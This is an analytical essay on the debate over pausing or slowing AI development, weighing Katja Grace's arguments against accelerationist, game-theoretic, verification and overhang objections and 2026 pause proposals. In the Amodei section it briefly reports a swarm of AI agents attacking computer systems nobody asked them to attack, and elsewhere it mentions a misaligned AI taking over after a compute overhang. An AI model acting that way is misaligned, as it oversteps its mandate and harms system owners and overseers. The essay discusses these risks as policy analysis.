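Grace points out that people often coordinate without any agreement, whereas much of the pessimism about rivals comes from picturing coordination as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, because it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would look odd. She thinks AI research could become similarly unpopular, or that countries could separately adopt similar rules, as they largely have on human cloning. Governments everywhere have a reason to adopt such rules, because they could otherwise lose power to machines they cannot control.

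The sand comparison works only if people are nearly certain that AGI would be disastrous. In Grace's game that means a *p* above 0.9, since below that a player who expects others to build has a reason to join in. Social disapproval could work at lower odds, but it is better at stopping things people do openly for little gain than a secret AGI project that promises a lot. Disapproval could still slow AI down by making it harder to hire researchers and raise money.

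She also asks who "we" are when people say that "we" would lose. Suppose the United States would restrain AI if China did not push ahead. Then China is well placed to reduce the risk, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would accept. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, much as Americans do. That shows researchers abroad can be reached, but it doesn't show that their governments would agree to anything.

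### Restraint between states

Some safety measures are too cheap to affect a race between countries. Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, so the rules would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about two times. But those rules mainly required companies to test their models and disclose their safety plans, and a pause would be far more expensive.

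In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) asks how far restraint could go. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He draws on Grace's games and adds his own example, in which the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its competitor gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects the other to rush should rush too, but if the other holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player's best move is to cooperate as long as the other does. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst of a rival can therefore bring it about.

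Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could restrain companies within its own borders. Between hostile states, computing power is the easiest thing to monitor, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and data centres are large. Better algorithms are harder to detect, and they make any hidden chips more useful. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI doubled the pace of research, those times would halve. But a pause might slow research, since researchers need computing power for experiments.

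Restarting AI development after a pause would also be difficult. Within one country, a regulator can inspect a company's secrets and decide whether its next model is safe enough. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their most valuable algorithms, and each country would expect its secrets to leak to the other. Carlsmith also fears that enforcing a global halt would require alarming surveillance and concentrate power, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. He still guesses that a large coalition could delay dangerous AI for at least a few years, though he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

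### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

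Amodei's plan is meant to include rivals. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others did the same. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's view that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who was in front. There was some sign that domestic rivals might follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, though praise does not commit them to anything. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

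Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation along these lines but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing safe AI was possible. That is close to Grace's reasoning about the suicide race, so he disagrees with her largely about how dangerous AI is. His point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but it applies to a mutual pause only if the other side would cheat, so the main difficulty is verification.

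Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the wait is only one part of his plan.

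Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. In Grace's game, a believable pause persuades a rival to hold back only if the rival puts the chance of doom above 45%. China's leaders may not think it is that high. According to Astral Codex Ten in 2025, they mostly did not believe in superintelligence and were content to follow a year or two behind. A government with those beliefs has little reason to race but also little reason to stop when the United States does, and each month of failed talks would shrink the American lead.

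## Accelerationist objections and the pause debates

According to Grace, most of the AI safety community of 2022 would have dismissed a proposal like Lifland's. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote in a later review of her essay that he and many others changed strategy around the time it appeared, and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. He found the essay's influence hard to measure but guessed that it was large, and he ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022.

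The timing is weak evidence of the essay's influence, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) dates the change to about 2023 and attributes it to ChatGPT, which made the general public aware of what AI might mean. Alexander, whose 2022 overview prompted part of Grace's essay, now thinks a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades, offers the best chance of survival. Some readers report that the essay influenced them. One wrote that Alexander's 2022 arguments had seemed really convincing until Grace answered them, though another reader accepted her individual points and still opposed a slowdown.

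In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The signatories argued that society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Grace's list includes the first two, but they are standard examples, and nothing shows that the signatories took them from her. In the podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, the host of Hear This Idea said that her essay had "preempted" the letter, referring to the order in which they appeared.

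Gain-of-function research is probably the closest precedent for the pause the letter requested. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later, with new rules for reviewing proposals. Eugenics is an odd item on the list, since people mainly rejected it as a political programme. No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause in response to the letter, and the public debate over whether one would be a good idea has continued.

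### What delay costs

Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible, or at least should not deliberately slow it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. He also listed "existential risk" among the names used for what he saw as a sixty-year campaign against technology. This resembles the charge of Luddism that Grace rejects.

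Andreessen counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but not any that rushing it would cause. This is consistent with his argument a few months earlier that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error. But someone who thinks AGI might kill everyone has to count both, and then the word "murder" applies at least as well to the people rushing.

Calling delay murder also assumes that preventing a cure is much worse than failing to look for one. In a later online argument about pausing AI, one participant defended that assumption by saying that someone who chooses not to advance medicine is merely declining to contribute, while a government that stops AI companies from advancing it does harm. Another replied that a surgeon who walks away mid-operation harms the patient too, and that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people who might have benefited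 from later discoveries.

This distinction is a problem for Grace's toothpaste example. A person who refuses radioactive toothpaste decides only for themselves, whereas a law against building AGI binds everyone, including people who would gladly take the risk. The obvious reply is that people who build AGI also decide for everyone, because they expose everyone else to the risk. That reply is sound if the danger is real, so the argument about coercion soon turns into one about the size of the risk.

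The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. As a rough illustration, if a person can expect forty more years of life without superintelligence and a thousand with it, barring catastrophe, then superintelligence lengthens that person's expected life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96%.

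That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most pause proposals would only delay it, which gives up much less. Roughly 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of humanity. Suppose safe superintelligence would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, and that building it today carries a 20% chance of killing everyone. If waiting a year brought that chance below about 19.4%, more of the people alive today could expect to survive than if it were built now. The delay would be a loss if safety researchers learned nothing that year, but they would not have to learn very much to make it worthwhile.

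Bostrom finds in his models that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Such a pause counts as slowing down in Grace's sense, so she and Bostrom disagree more about when to stop than about whether stopping can ever be right.

Bostrom also sets aside the interests of people not yet born, which greatly affects the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Few people are utilitarians of that kind, but many would object to risking the whole human future to lengthen the lives of the present generation, and they need not accept the 96% figure. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a response to some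 of his earlier remarks, presents a choice between never building a machine in the image of the human mind and a very high chance that humans soon disappear for good, and favors never building it.

Other opponents of a slowdown care more about freedom than about cures. Reece (2026), a software developer who was unsure whether to agree, quoted the technology newsletter Stratechery. Its author would rather "roll the dice" than accept national or global regulation of intelligence, because "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." This argument has little force for anyone who thinks catastrophe is highly likely, since people killed in a catastrophe would lose their freedom too, but many people might find it persuasive at a 1% risk.

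### Whether a pause would end

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause probably wouldn't end, though all the calculations about waiting assume that it would. On this account, AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and by growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum and investors would leave, so only Moore's law would remain. wolajacy reverses a well-known warning about AI, saying that if no one builds it, everyone dies, and thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

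Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised almost the reverse worry in a comment on Grace's essay. He thought that slowing AI would create more of an overhang, meaning unused potential that could make progress jump later. If companies stop large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, whoever resumes can do much more at once, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites, and the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. A company that resumed with its old budget after a two-year pause would then have about sixteen times as much effective computing power. Without the pause, it would have got at least that far, but in smaller steps, with time to notice problems at each one.

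These two worries weaken each other. If unused potential builds up during a pause, restarting becomes easier and more tempting, so the pause is unlikely to last forever. If investors leave and research declines, less of that potential builds up. Even in wolajacy's scenario, Moore's law continues. If computing costs halve every two years, a training run that costs ten billion dollars today would cost about ten million after twenty years, or after only about five if algorithms also kept improving at their recent pace. An AI winter could therefore postpone superintelligence by a decade or two, which would be very bad for people who are old now, but it is hard to see how lost momentum alone could prevent it permanently.

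Grace argued in 2022 that delay is "probably finite by default". She found the fear that it would be permanent so strange that she suspected she was missing some of the reasoning. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this fear to meeting someone who is on fire and doesn't want her to put the fire out, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so good, people won't forget about it.

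The main danger is that a paused technology becomes less attractive, rather than forgotten. A commenter on Grace's *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) gave the example of nuclear power, which nobody forgot but which became steadily less attractive as costs rose. This is the best historical support for the fear that a pause would be permanent, but it is limited because some countries kept building reactors and the others had good substitutes. Most of the other precedents ended. Biologists lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments within a few years, and the taboo on geoengineering research lasted about three decades.

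The larger risk is probably that people who want a permanent halt will get one. Alexander's preferred plan includes an option to strengthen a pause so that it can last indefinitely, and another commenter on Grace's post expected campaigners to move from stopping deployment to stopping development and then to "making it permanent". One remedy is to specify in the plan how the pause would end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its most advanced training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if other companies do not follow. This covers the case where others keep training, but if everyone stops, someone still has to decide what evidence of safety would be enough to start again.

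### Allies with other reasons

Habryka agreed with most of Grace's arguments but had a reservation related to Luddism. He thinks technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this creates a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. The risk of extinction may be serious enough to overcome that presumption. But the arguments he saw winning support for slowing AI were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the decline of traditional romance. He argued that anyone who thinks those are reasons to stop AI should also oppose a huge amount of other technology.

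He found these arguments tempting because they offered an easy way to make progress, at least locally. He thought an alliance with the people who made them was probably right, but he worried that it is hard to work with allies without starting to share their beliefs. Such alliances now exist. Before a march on the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned for July 2026, an organiser described a coalition of six groups, most of them concerned with AI safety but including the National Union of Healthcare Workers.

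Matthew Barnett had objected to this sort of alliance in 2022, in the post about digital artists described earlier. He thought the artists' way of delaying AI was badly targeted. If Congress rewrote copyright law to please them, companies might have to train commercial models only on very permissively licensed data, such as public domain works, and alignment researchers would lose access to data they could generally obtain.

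One reader made good points in reply. Supporting the artists on a particular law is different from adopting their whole programme, which nobody had proposed as far as the reader knew. Strict copyright rules would also cut the income of companies doing risky work and set precedents that courts could apply to other kinds of AI. And showing that a law would make alignment research harder isn't enough, because the law might make dangerous research harder still. The reader was right to compare the two effects, but neither the reader nor Barnett had evidence about which would be larger.

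In 2022 Grace argued that obstruction "doesn't need discernment", because ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually unintentionally, and obstructing a field takes far less understanding than advancing it. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with her answer to the charge of Luddism, which relies on telling good technologies from bad ones, whereas a clumsy law may slow medical AI as much as AGI.

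Her position is still consistent. A person can want most technology and support a crude law because nothing better is available, much as an aviation regulator might ground every aircraft of one model while engineers look for a fault. She would have to count the lost benefits against the law. Her reasons don't become Luddite just because somebody else supports the same law to save jobs. Whether that other person is a Luddite depends on whether they would oppose a perfectly safe machine that put people out of work.

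Supporters' different motives would matter most at the end of a pause. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to lift the pause once researchers can show that AGI is safe, but someone who wants to protect jobs does not, since safe AGI might destroy more jobs than a dangerous one that nobody dares to use. A coalition can therefore agree on when to pause but not on when to resume, and the fear of a permanent pause would grow as the coalition came closer to success.

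### The proposals of 2026

Grace's defence against the charge of Luddism works best for a proposal that names the technology to be stopped and leaves the rest alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected that it goes too far. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, has called for a ban on superintelligence only. Neither Marcus nor Miotti is an accelerationist, and they differ over which AI a law should cover, as one would expect from people choosing among technologies.

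Drawing the line is difficult because nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists. A law has to regulate something officials can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training or a model's test scores. A low limit also stops useful systems, while a high one may let a dangerous system through. Shah warned in 2022 that restrictions on AGI companies might bind those that employ AGI safety teams and miss those that dismiss the idea of AGI and say they are just building powerful tools.

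"Pause" can refer to delays of very different lengths. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic has agreed to try waiting fourteen days before using a new model in AI research. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Such measures are hard to call hostile to technology, but they do little of what Grace wanted from a slowdown. The charge of Luddism and the benefits lost to delay are more serious concerns for pauses that last years.

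Grace has become much more definite since her tentative guess in 2022. By the summer of 2026 she was arguing for a pause as soon as possible, against people who wanted to save it for a later, more dangerous moment. She thought that stopping would take time, so AI would keep improving after the decision, and that waiting until everyone was confident the models were dangerous would mean starting very late. She also thought one pause would make the next easier by putting the mechanisms in place and showing that it could be done.

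Commenters questioned whether an early pause would be useful practice for a later one. One argued that because many people came to judge COVID-19 restrictions more harshly, a second round might meet more resistance. Another thought an early pause was equally likely to raise or lower the chances of a later one, since a pause with little visible benefit could discredit the idea. A third complained that Grace had not specified what "pause now" meant. That is a fair criticism of a proposal, but she was mainly asking whether people who favoured some later pause had good reasons to wait.

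In her post of 10 November 2026, Grace wrote that it is "way, way, way more important" to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much. She called it obvious that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation. She added that badly designed rules usually do damage by slowing things down, which she counts as the smaller harm. She also thought that involving the public was not very dangerous. She said she had written these points quickly, and she acknowledged, as she had in 2022, that she might be missing something about whether a pause would end.

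Whether Grace is right that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny depends on how long it lasts and whom one counts. If AGI could prevent every death, ten years of needless delay would mean about 620 million preventable deaths. A 7.5% chance of extinction, the midpoint of the median estimate in her survey, has roughly the same expected toll among people now living. The 620 million figure overstates the harm of delay, since no technology would save everyone at once, and it leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would make her claim easy to defend. If one counts only people now living, her claim holds for a delay of a year or two but becomes doubtful for one of several decades. Her confidence that under-regulation is the worse mistake therefore depends partly on her belief that a halt would end.
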